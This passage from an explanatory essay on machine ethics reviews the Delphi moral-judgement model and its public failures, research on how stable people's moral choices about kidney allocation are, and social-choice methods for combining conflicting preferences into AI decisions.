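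The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples came from a smaller number of separate judgements. The researchers turned each Social Chemistry rule into up to six examples: the action alone, the action in its situation, each of these as a question, and the rule in its original and reversed forms. About 87% of the Norm Bank came from 292,000 rules in this way.

The finished model gave three kinds of answer:

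- **Free-form.** It labelled an action good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and added a short phrase, such as "it's rude".
- **Yes or no.** It agreed or disagreed with a moral statement. For "women cannot be scientists", the answer was "no, women can".
- **Relative.** It picked the more acceptable of two actions. It ranked stabbing someone with a cheeseburger above stabbing someone over a cheeseburger.

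### How closely it matched the crowd

Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's accuracy by showing a sample of its answers to crowd workers. Three workers judged each answer, and it counted as correct if most of them found it plausible. The researchers compared Delphi with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading general language model at the time, which they had given 30 worked examples.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 |
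|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | 92.1% | 83.9% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Choosing between two actions | 77.8% | 52.6% |
| Free-form answers to harder questions | 80.6% | 75.8% |

(The third row measures agreement with existing labels, and guessing would score about 50%.)

The paper's summary compares Delphi's 92.1% with 52.3% for GPT-3 given no examples, but these are different measures. The 52.3% is GPT-3's accuracy at sorting actions into bad and not bad. Delphi scored 94.5% on that task, and a program that always gave the most common label would have scored 66.1%.

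The harder questions came from early users of the demonstration and from crowd workers, who told the researchers what they would want to ask an AI system. On these questions, Delphi's lead over GPT-3 shrank from about eight percentage points to five. The result on these questions is probably a better guide to its performance in public than the 92.1%, because most everyday questions are easy. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later reported in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) that training on 0.1% of the examples gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the whole set. A high average is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unusual cases.

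Delphi learned how context changes a judgement. It judged mowing the lawn late at night "rude", but "okay" for someone living in the middle of nowhere. On 259 situations that the researchers built by adding context in this way, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. A model trained on a small mixture of plain actions and actions in context did better than one trained on seven times as many plain actions (89.7% against 87.1%). These results are good evidence for the bottom-up approach, since nobody had written the exceptions down as rules.

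### Ask Delphi meets the public

The demonstration, Ask Delphi, opened on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). It received millions of inputs in its first few weeks, according to the institute itself (AI2, 2021). Users could mark whether they agreed with each answer, and the researchers wanted this feedback to find out where the model failed.

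They soon had plenty. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes what happened when someone varied the amount that a parent spends on Christmas presents. Spending $15 was "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million were both "okay", and only $15 billion was "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that becoming a robot was "bad" but becoming a cyborg was "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues published more examples themselves when they revised their paper:

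| Input | Answer | Changed input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |

Other answers were prejudiced. Futurism called Delphi "super racist" in the headline of *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry for Delphi's racially biased answers. Jiang and colleagues later listed "black people walking towards you at night" among the inputs that the demonstration got wrong.

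Carnegie Council reported that the institute added a disclaimer within days and, soon afterwards, three checkboxes that users had to tick before asking anything. According to Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, the software was reportedly updated three times, after which it labelled committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy" as wrong.

The original paper had included a test for prejudice, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A later, fuller version combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, 6.1% of those about groups such as rich, poor or homeless people, and none of those about gender or sexual orientation. Yet Carnegie Council reported that visitors found it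 fairly easy to get sexist answers. The test probably missed this because it used formal statements of rights, which even a prejudiced person might accept, whereas the visitors described people and situations.

### A survey result or a verdict?

Talat and colleagues (2021) made the most important criticism of Delphi within weeks of its launch, and it would apply even if Delphi had never made an embarrassing mistake. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, they disputed the claim that Delphi was a model of descriptive ethics and called it "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", meaning ethics that tells people what they ought to do. On their view, a system that condenses many people's judgements into one answer about right and wrong prescribes, whatever its builders intend. They also questioned whether the Norm Bank was a sound foundation and whether it was as diverse as Jiang and colleagues had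 suggested.

Jiang and colleagues replied in the revised paper that reporting a common belief does not mean endorsing it. The World Values Survey has published majority opinions on moral questions since 1981, and it is not generally seen as an attempt to enforce them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports that a certain percentage of people in a certain country hold a view. Delphi's output was "it's wrong" or "you shouldn't", with no percentage and no country. A reader couldn't tell whether nearly all the annotators agreed or a third of them objected. The builders could have closed much of this gap by displaying the spread of opinion, and they named that as a question for future research. (How to combine conflicting judgements fairly is a separate problem, which a later section discusses.)

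The human-rights test shows the same confusion in Delphi. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Some of Delphi's apparent prejudice was therefore probably a prediction about how the world treats poor people, worded as a moral judgement.

Talat and colleagues also argued that conflicting judgements are normal in a description of what people think but cannot be reconciled in a normative system. Jiang and colleagues had a better answer to this objection, which was that moral philosophers routinely begin with contradictory intuitions and adjust both intuitions and principles until they fit, a method called reflective equilibrium. Contradictory inputs are therefore no obstacle in principle. But Delphi didn't make these adjustments, as its builders acknowledged, so their answer applies to a system they had not yet built.

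The 2021 paper described Delphi's sources as diverse but acknowledged that they mainly reflected English-speaking culture in the United States. The 2025 account stated more bluntly that the judgements came "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US". In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser and colleagues (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. They found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with the groups who had supplied the labels, as one would expect if the training had worked. It would therefore have been misleading to describe Delphi's output as "people think this is wrong", since most of the world's people had no part in it.

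Jiang and colleagues chose to learn from examples partly so that scientists would not have to impose their own values, but the choice of examples reintroduced those values. One of the five collections deliberately left out divisive issues such as capital punishment, and the researchers included another specifically to counter racism and sexism. They were right to include it, but it meant they were no longer only recording common opinion.

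### From an oracle to a component

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 account. They call for combining judgements learned from people with principles imposed from above. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's moral judgements and argued 20 years later that ethics must "work from both ends". They tried two ways of combining judgements with principles.

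The simpler one, Delphi+, added training data in areas where the first model had done badly. The researchers took 78,131 inputs from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender or religion, and had at least three annotators check each answer. Errors on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other, a hybrid system, checks Delphi's verdict against related verdicts. It works in four steps:

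1. It rewords the input and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" contains "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It obtains Delphi's verdict on each version and each part. It also applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain.
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. An optimiser looks for the set of verdicts that keeps as many as possible, weighted by importance, while avoiding contradictions. The majority of that set decides the answer.

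On its own, Delphi rated the genocide example neutral, while the hybrid rated it negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged inputs from the demonstration, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank questions. The hybrid's greater advantage is that a person can see which verdicts conflicted and correct a rule.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed using Delphi to assist other software instead of advising people. In one experiment, a language model wrote short stories one sentence at a time. It produced five candidates for each sentence, and Delphi's scores determined which one to keep. Readers rated these stories 12% to 30% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than those from the best alternative, and the writing was no worse. Members of the Delphi team also worked on projects that used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful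 actions and to make dialogue systems safer.

Whether Delphi failed to transfer to practice depends on the use in question. It was never meant to serve as a moral adviser. The revised paper opposed using it as an authority or a source of advice, and the 2025 account repeats that it is not ready to guide daily decisions. The public could reasonably have thought otherwise, because the website was named after an oracle and told people what they shouldn't do.

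Delphi was meant to become a component of other systems. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that conversational agents and caregiver robots needed the ability to make moral judgements, and they described Delphi's handling of context as a promising sign for deploying "technology like Delphi into the real world". Its known uses are all experiments. They released the data through a request form and asked anyone who wanted the trained model to contact them, which suits researchers better than product teams. Delphi therefore stays on the second rung of the ladder, test against judgement. The demonstration received millions of inputs, but it was not a field trial, because its purpose was to let people probe the system, not rely on it for real decisions.

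### What a newer model could and could not repair

Some of Delphi's weaknesses came from the language model it was built on, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters. Delphi took "break a leg" literally and judged it rude, and it handled times and sums of money erratically. Better language models should make fewer of these mistakes.

GPT-4 matched the Norm Bank's labels 79.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Delphi. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general models still needed explicit moral teaching. The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples in the same format and GPT-4 had been given none. GPT-3 had improved from 60.2% to 82.8% with at most 30 examples, so much of its original shortfall was probably due to unfamiliarity with the task.

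A better language model trained on the same data would still have the method's limits. It would learn the opinions of the same American crowd workers and present them without showing how many disagreed. Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean, and a more fluent model could repeat that mistake if it learned only from the same annotators. The format was also a limit, because every training example paired a short description with a verdict. Delphi therefore learned to answer at once, even when a sensible person would first have asked what had happened.

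Delphi's answers about genocide had two causes. A pleasant phrase such as "creates jobs" could outweigh the act in the model's output, which suggests moral performance on familiar questions without much moral competence. The Norm Bank also contained few extreme trade-offs, since people who write to advice columns rarely ask about mass killing. More examples can fill such a gap once somebody has noticed it. Visitors to Delphi's website thought of new test cases within days, whereas GenEth, with its six driving cases, had depended on an ethicist to think of the next one.

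## Can moral judgements be measured reliably?

The researchers who built the kidney-exchange weights and Delphi treated a person's answer to a moral question as evidence of what that person thought. Like most researchers who do this, they asked each person on only one occasion. Building a model from such answers assumes that people already have a settled view, that a choice between two options reveals it, and that the features listed in the question are the ones they care about. Later studies, mostly about imaginary kidney patients, suggest that all three assumptions are roughly true in easy cases and often false in hard ones.

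### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. They expected nearly everyone to give the same answer to three of the repeated comparisons, and opinion to be divided on the other three.

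In one disputed case, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited seven years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Patient A received 63% of the choices.

The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that match the one they gave most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable.

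| | People analysed | Stability on easy comparisons | Stability on hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One | 19 | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Study Two | 52 | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

(In Study One, people turned out to disagree much about only one of the hard comparisons, the one with 89.7%.)

These figures can make people look steadier than they are. Two answers picked at random from the person who chose A eight times out of ten will differ 36% of the time. Somebody who tossed a coin for every answer would still score about 62% for stability over ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

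Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the instability. Study Two asked people to confirm every choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back instead of confirming less than 2% of the time. They also took longer, on average, over answers that departed from their usual one. Instability was more closely related to how close the participant's valuations of the two patients were, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices. This is a problem for anyone building a model, because the close cases that reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another also produce the least reliable answers.

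### A larger test

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They planned five sessions, up to three days apart, and analysed the 404 participants who completed at least three with valid answers. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight features per patient, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Two of the six were lopsided, with seven features favouring one patient. The hardest two had four features on each side, as in this example:

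| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when a comparison strongly favoured one option. People who took more features into account were less consistent.

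Six repeated questions might miss a broader change in how somebody decides, so the researchers also measured model stability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers, ran each pair of models on the same 10,000 random comparisons, counted how often the two picked the same patient, and corrected for chance. For example, if the models from Monday and Thursday agree on 85% of comparisons, and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A score of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

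Model stability can be low even when a person has not changed, because 60 answers give only a rough picture of how anyone decides. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. Without the correction for chance, models trained on different sessions agreed on about 88% of comparisons for the simulated participants and about 80% for real people. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from the method.

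They were also surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often, about 74% of the time. But they trained each of those models on all of a person's sessions, whereas they trained the models for comparing a person with herself on only one session each. The comparison therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

People with less stable judgements were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were below the median on both kinds of stability with the 147 who were above it on both. Neural networks trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The difference was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. However, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every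 group.

Part of this extra error is unavoidable. If a woman gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time, even though it is right about her settled view. But for three of the four sessions used for training, errors in the unstable group also became more common as the number of questions between the training and test data grew. That is harder to explain as fluctuation alone, and some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

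### When people would rather not choose

Even a stable answer may not express a preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 questions about kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to let a coin flip decide, and did so in about 30% of their answers.

Neither leaving out the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient gave the same result as in the forced group. Both methods should have worked if, as economists often assume, people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good.

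| Group and method of counting | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips left out | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split evenly | 77% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. A forced choice therefore records a person's leaning but not their reluctance to act on it. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant because both patients have a strong claim, because each is better in some respect, or because they don't want to "play god". A survey without a coin-flip option records these people's answers as ordinary votes, just as the Moral Machine recorded a preference from visitors who might have wanted to treat everyone equally.

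### The reasons behind the choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 members of the American public, held to find out how people arrive at such choices. The interviewers asked which features of a patient should matter, presented three comparisons, and asked participants to explain their decisions.

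Four people changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information, which they said might change their answer. Another participant made a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A survey would have recorded that choice the same way as a confident one.

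Ten people used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature uneven weight. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A simple weighted sum cannot represent either rule, since it gives every extra child or year the same weight.

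Participants also treated the listed features as signs of other things. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient urgently needed a kidney, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some as a place in a queue. Some thought heavy drinking meant that a patient would not look after a new kidney, and others thought it meant the patient was partly to blame. Two people can therefore make identical choices for different reasons. If a hospital added a direct measure of urgency to its records, someone who had used waiting time only to judge urgency should then ignore it, but someone who believes in queues should still take it into account. Their earlier choices don't show which reason each person had, so a model trained on those choices could mispredict their judgements once the descriptions of patients improved.

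Better models can deal with the thresholds. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) designed one that can learn a threshold for each feature and let one feature alter the effect of another. They tested it on the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A standard weighted model had not captured this. Yet the new model's average accuracy was 90% in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for the standard one. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a model has captured somebody's reasoning. The difference between the models would matter more if they were used to explain advice, or to give it about patients unlike those in the survey.

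### Which judgement should count?

If somebody favours patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, a model's builder has to decide which answer to use. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues consider using the earlier answer, the later one, some combination of the two, or neither. They argue that the decision depends on why the answer changed. A builder should follow a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness, but may not be able to tell them apart from the answers alone. For example, participants with stable answers tended to rely more, as the sessions went on, on the patient feature that was most important to them. This may be because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were saving effort.

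Some evidence suggests that short-term changes in moral judgements are mostly noise. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% switched sides. People who had switched were more likely to switch again when asked a third time, whereas judgements changed for good reasons should have lasted. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. People can forget why they changed their minds, so the true share could be higher. The dilemmas also differ from choices between patients, though the ratings were about as stable as those in earlier studies of other moral questions.

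Reflection does not necessarily lead to one answer either. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of judgements favoured the greater good when people answered by intuition, 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after they discussed the dilemmas in a group. Most people would probably trust a considered judgement over a quick one, but it is less obvious whether group discussion improves a judgement further or adds pressure to conform. A builder's choice among these conditions already affects the verdict.

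Some instability needs no correction, because a person who thinks two patients have equally good claims can pick one today and the other tomorrow without contradicting themselves. But it is unclear how a program should use such answers. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, patient A received 52.9% of the choices. A rule based on that majority would always favour patients like A, even though many of the people who chose A may have had no firm preference.

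### Repeating, discussing and explaining

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question several times. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match her usual one about 90% of the time. But people drop out, and in the larger study only 132 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Repetition also doesn't help when a question leaves out the answer a person wants to give.

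Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of how stable each participant was to a model of the group's choices. Accuracy rose in four of six tests and fell in two, always by less than one percentage point. This is weak evidence against repetition, because they did not test whether averaging a person's answers gives a better estimate of her view.

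Deliberation changes people's judgements more. In *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation on COVID-19 Pandemic Triage*, 41 of 46 participants reported at least some change in their views on the criteria for rationing critical care in a pandemic after discussing them online. Deliberation can also make people more certain without bringing them closer to agreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes a jury that began with a majority in favour of changing the law, several uncertain members and one opponent. It ended with nine firmly in favour, five firmly against and one undecided. This improves measurement, because most jurors now had a definite view to record, but it makes their views harder to combine.

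Deliberation takes far more time than a survey. A Canadian deliberation on kidney allocation, described in *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria*, took five two-hour sessions over five weeks. It gave policymakers recommendations along with the participants' reasons for and against them, which a survey of 60 quick choices cannot provide.

However, people's stated reasons have to be checked against their choices. In the larger survey, the participants with the most stable answers showed the biggest mismatch between the features they called important and those that best predicted their choices, probably because they listed more features than they used. A sensible procedure would combine the methods by repeating the hard questions, showing people where they contradicted themselves, and asking which answer they stand by and why.

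### Could this explain why the models went unused?

Unstable answers are a serious problem for a program meant to advise one person according to her own values. The program has no one else's data to average out her lapses, and it could be 90% accurate overall but still often wrong in close cases, where she is most likely to want help.

Random errors in people's answers matter less for a rule based on a whole population. Suppose 70% of people really favour patient A, and everybody gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. The survey would then show 64% in favour of A, so the ranking would stay the same. In the kidney-exchange simulations, the ranking was nearly all that mattered. Errors that bias everyone's answers in the same direction are worse, because surveying more people repeats them. Forced choices and missing features can both produce such errors.

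The fair comparison is with human decision-makers, who are inconsistent too. It is unclear how inconsistent doctors are about these choices, because the kidney studies tested lay people with nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues thought that doctors or patients might respond differently. If doctors are as inconsistent as the participants were, a program has the advantage of treating identical cases alike. But a badly measured weight affects every patient the program ranks, not just the few affected by a doctor's bad day.

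The history of these models suggests that unreliable measurement was not the main obstacle. MedEthEx and SIROCCO did not use public surveys, and they came no closer to practical use than Delphi did. The American kidney exchange adopted a formula even though a committee had set some of its points by rough analogy with others.

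## Can conflicting moral judgements be combined fairly?

Even with a perfect record of what each person thinks, a program would still need a way to decide what to do when people disagree. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the task of acting on society's views into three choices for the designer: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

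Deciding who has standing, meaning whose views count, can determine much of the result before anyone answers a question. A driverless car that learns its driving style from its occupants counts only their preferences, so it may drive faster and pollute more than people outside would like. Views can also be aggregated without anyone deliberately choosing a method. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

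Some designers want to follow public opinion to avoid imposing their own ethics, or to avoid thinking about ethics at all. Baum argues that they can't fully avoid either. The public could vote on who should have standing, but somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, just as men voted to give American women the vote. He is right that designers can't delegate everything, but he also accepts that they impose less when they consult the public, and choosing the voters is a smaller imposition than choosing every verdict.

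### One model from 1.3 million voters

The most ambitious attempt at aggregation used data from the Moral Machine. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors and built a system that can choose between any set of crash outcomes. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect.** Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
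2. **Learn.** The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die. It estimates a weight for each number from a voter's choices. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's utility for that voter.
3. **Summarise.** It averages each weight over all the voters.
4. **Choose.** When a car faces a dilemma, it picks the outcome with the highest utility under the average weights.

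The third step is there for speed, since a car in an emergency has no time to consult over a million separate models.

In the second step, the chance that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is Φ(u_A − u_B), where u is utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the result of the fourth step doesn't depend on the voting rule, even though voting rules often disagree about who has won. Their proof uses a property they called swap dominance. A swap-dominates B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Under the average weights, the outcome with the highest utility swap-dominates all the others. Any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support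 must then include that outcome among its winners. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so the car can compare the outcomes' utilities instead of running an election.

This result is elegant, but it applies to an imaginary electorate generated from the average weights, and the real voters may be divided in ways the average doesn't show. The voting rule no longer matters at the fourth step because the third step already determines how disagreement is treated.

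On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much averaging loses, not how often the system would agree with the actual voters, whose collective choice in new cases nobody knows. The individual models were also rough, since each estimated 23 weights from about 14 answers, though the researchers expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

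### Two mild preferences against one strong one

Suppose there are three voters. The first two each give A a utility 1 higher than B's, and the third gives A a utility 5 lower than B's. A majority vote picks A by two to one, but averaging picks B, because the average difference is (1 + 1 − 5) / 3 = −1. The averaged summary would represent these three people as an electorate in which 84% prefer B.

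Whether averaging or a majority vote is fairer depends on why the third voter's preference is so strong. If A and B are possible sites for a noisy workshop, and the majority's choice would save the first two voters a short walk but keep the third awake at night, averaging seems fairer because a majority vote ignores how much she stands to lose. A majority vote seems fairer if she has nothing at stake except an opinion about how her neighbours should live, because averaging lets her overrule two people by feeling more strongly than they do.

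Averaging also assumes that one unit of utility means the same thing for everyone, which choices alone can't establish. If all of one voter's utilities are multiplied by ten, she still ranks every pair of options as before, but she has ten times the influence on the average. The voting-based system bases its unit on how consistently a voter chooses, so a difference of −5 means that she would almost never choose A. A voter can therefore get a large number for a mild preference that never changes, while someone torn between two serious claims can get a small one. The people who gave unstable answers in the kidney studies would lose influence under this method, even if they cared as much as everyone else.

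Some people would reject the idea of a scale. Baum points out that many hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same of restricting how people drive, a program could record two infinite strengths in opposite directions. Capping the strengths makes it possible to add them, but misrepresents both people's views.

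Ignoring how strongly people prefer one option to another can also cause a problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other option.

### How much a minority loses

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what averaging does to minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical members, and treated a group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows measures disagreement. At 90° the groups disagree about half of all pairs of options, and at 180° about all of them. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the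 two groups. This formula gives the following results when everyone answers honestly:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20% | 40% |
| 90° | 16% | 37% |
| 150° | 6% | 26% |

A minority gets almost its proportional share if its views are close to the majority's, but much less if they are very different.

Whether this is unfair depends on what it is compared with. If the same two groups voted on each case separately, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging is better for minorities than majority rule. Feffer and colleagues compared averaging with proportional influence, a reasonable ideal but one that few elections meet on any single question.

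This advantage disappears when the groups answer strategically. A majority that knows roughly what the minority will report can exaggerate in the opposite direction, so that the average exactly matches the majority's true position. Against a 20% minority, the majority never has to tilt its arrow by more than about 14.5°. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and hold nearly opposite views, there may be no stable outcome.

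The proof assumes that groups report their weights directly and know how the other groups will answer. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not know how others would answer, and they had no obvious reason to lie, since the website did not control any cars. Strategic answers would be a more serious worry in a system that allocated resources. American hospitals already withheld their easily matched patient-donor pairs from the national kidney exchange out of self-interest. People could also try to shift public opinion before anyone measures it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers this a major danger that earlier work had missed.

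Two alternatives are harder to manipulate. One takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, so no individual can gain by exaggerating. But if there are two groups, each with identical preferences, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other alternative picks one person at random and follows her preferences. A 20% minority then wins exactly 20% of disputes, and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have mostly found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's opinion.

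### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A kidney exchange makes many decisions, so different people's views can prevail in different matches, which makes chance easier to accept. Freedman's 2020 proposal uses this by sampling from the range of preferences. She used the original survey's answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer varied across the population, instead of giving each patient profile one score. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the software draws a set of weights at random, regardless of the donor's own opinions, and uses it to value the kidney the donor could give. As in the original version, the weights only break ties.

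Freedman compared three algorithms in 50 simulated runs of five years each. She ranked the recipient of each donation from 1 (the most preferred profile) to 8, using the weights drawn for that donation. The median rank was 3.24 for her method, 3.66 for a single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three algorithms matched about the same share of patients. Patients with unpopular profiles did better under her method than under the single set of scores, but worse than under equal treatment.

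The improvement in rank is less impressive than it looks, because her algorithm was designed to satisfy the same randomly drawn weights that she used to judge it. The result for unpopular profiles doesn't have this problem, so it is the better argument for her method. Her method also replaces an ordinary optimiser's arbitrary tie-breaking with a random draw that at least reflects somebody's values, though a patient might still object to missing out on a kidney because of that draw.

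Another approach, called virtual democracy, keeps a separate model of every voter and holds a simulated election for each decision. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, developed the theory while working with a charity that decides which organisation receives each food donation (a later section covers that project). The project had few voters and no split-second decisions, so it did not need to merge the voters' models. Each voter had made roughly 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90% of them correctly. The remaining errors raised the question of which voting rule would usually give the same result with predicted votes as with real ones.

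Kahng and colleagues recommended the Borda count. With ten options, it gives nine points to a voter's first choice, eight to the second, and so on down to zero. They proved that if one option is ahead of another by a moderate margin in the true vote, prediction errors are very unlikely to reverse their order under this rule, and that the risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that no such guarantee holds for a large family of rules that follow majority opinion on each pair of options.

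Suppose 52 of 100 voters rank food pantry X first and Y second out of ten, while the other 48 rank Y first and X last. A majority prefers X to Y. If the models mix up neighbouring options 10% of the time, about five of the 52 votes switch to Y, but hardly any of the 48 switch to X, because those voters ranked the two pantries so far apart. The models then predict a majority of about 53 to 47 for Y.

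The Borda count picks Y with or without the errors, by 848 points to 468 in the true vote. It is stable here partly because it never followed the majority. It treats distance in a ranking as a sign of how strongly voters prefer one option to another, which brings back some of the problem with averaging. Its result also depends on which other options are available. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of an electorate split evenly between two rankings, X-U-V-Y-W and Y-W-X-U-V. X wins the Borda count with six points to Y's five. If U and V drop out, Y beats X by three points to two, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Noothigattu and colleagues' own averaging method cannot produce such a reversal.

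Newer work gives the Borda count some support on fairness as well as accuracy. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested voting rules against the criterion that any group of voters should be able to block a share of the options proportional to its size. A rule designed to meet this criterion did best. Among four standard rules, the Borda count came closest to meeting it, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, was furthest from it.

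### Committees do this without a theory

No rule for combining votes satisfies every reasonable requirement, but institutions still make decisions. The American kidney committee agreed on its points system, and the German ethics commission published its rules even though its members could not agree about one kind of emergency. Committee members can bargain, support the same rule for different reasons, or leave a question open.

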